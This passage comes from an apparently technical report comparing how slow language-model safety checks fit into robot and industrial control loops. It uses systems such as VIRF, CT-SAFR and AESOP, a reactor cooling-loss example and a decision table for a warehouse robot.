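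Sinha and colleagues also criticise earlier uses of language models in robotics for relying on a "quasi-static" assumption, under which the timing of the robot's actions isn't critical. That sounds like a direct criticism of Wu and colleagues' position, which expects the agent to think before it acts.

Separating two meanings of "in the loop" resolves much of the disagreement. A check can be in the loop in the narrow sense that the next command has to wait for it, or in the broad sense that its result can change what the machine does later in the same task.

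| System | Slow step | What waits for it | What the machine does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIRF | 1–2 s to verify a plan step | The whole plan | Stands by |
| CT-SAFR | 462 ms for four checks | The proposed action | Depends on the robot's other controls |
| AESOP | Up to 1.5 s for a language model in simulation | Only the choice between resuming and recovering | Flies on a path that keeps recovery options open |

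AESOP's language model is in the loop only in the broad sense, because the drone gets a new command every 0.1 s without waiting for the model. Wu and colleagues could accept this and still hold that a 1 s check is too slow for reactive control. VIRF could replace AESOP's language model if it had an up-to-date description of the scene. When it checks in parallel, it can report a result in about 3 s, which is within the 4.3 s that Sinha and colleagues allowed in their flights with a real drone. But the scene description took 168 s to produce in VIRF's tests.

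Kim and colleagues sort safety methods by when they act: before the robot starts, while it generates an action, or during execution. VIRF acts before the robot starts, and AESOP acts during execution. CT-SAFR is harder to place, because a warehouse robot may already be driving when its model proposes the next action. Kim and colleagues stress that all these methods belong to one closed-loop system, so a designer can't use this classification to decide which command has to wait for a check.

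*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) takes a different approach, combining slow planning with fast checking. A large vision-language-action model produces a block of actions and a compact summary of the situation. At each step, a small model uses that summary and the latest image to predict what the action should be. If its prediction differs too much from the planned action, the robot calls the large model again. The small model can run at or near the control frequency, so this check is in the loop even in the narrow sense. Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that an action is safe, since both may miss the same hazard.

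Temel's claim is reasonable for a warehouse robot that approves a new movement every second or two and has a faster way to brake, but not for the racing car in the table. Sinha and colleagues' claim depends on having somewhere safe to go while the model works. If the planner can keep a recovery path open for long enough, even choosing a landing site at 2.5 m/s becomes a deliberative task. But a drone in a narrow tunnel with no room to turn or hover might have no recovery path, so the slow check would have to come before it entered.

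### Fast and slow decisions in one machine

The tasks in an industry don't all belong to one class. Grid operators schedule power stations a day ahead, but a protection relay has to detect a short circuit and disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. D'Agati and colleagues describe a similar range within a single industrial cell, where safety interlocks respond in under 50 ms and planning takes minutes. Their system checks commands such as restarting a conveyor, which fall between these two speeds.

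A decision can also change class while a process is running. Suppose a chemical reactor has lost its cooling at 80°C and must not exceed 120°C. It heats up by 1°C a minute at first, and the rate rises smoothly, doubling with every 10°C:

| Temperature | Heating rate | Time left before 120°C |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 1°C a minute | 13.5 min |
| 90°C | 2°C a minute | 6.3 min |
| 100°C | 4°C a minute | 2.7 min |
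| 110°C | 8°C a minute | 0.9 min |

A two-minute chain of checks, including a call to an engineer, would fit in the time available at 80°C but not at 110°C. The emergency cooling also needs time to work. Even for a batch that normally takes all day, the designer should therefore set a temperature, perhaps 90°C, above which an automatic system acts without waiting for the checks.

The example robot makes both kinds of decision on every trip:

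| Decision | Slow tail fits? | Facts last? | Safe to wait? | Can undo? | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the steering at 2 m/s | No | No | Only after stopping | Usually | A fast filter on every command |
| Cross a junction where people walk | Yes, if it stops first | No | Yes, before the junction | Usually, by backing out | Slow checks before arrival, then a new distance reading |
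| Choose the next pallet | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | The whole chain in sequence |
| Tip a load into a waste crusher | Yes | Yes, if the area is closed off | Yes | No | The whole chain and a person, just before tipping |

It is better to give each of the robot's four decisions its own row than to label the whole robot "fast" or "slow". A "fast" label would leave the language-model check and the human reply out of all four decisions, including the one that destroys the load, while a "slow" label would make every steering command wait for the full chain of checks. The designer should also add a row wherever a change in speed, temperature or surroundings would change one of the answers.
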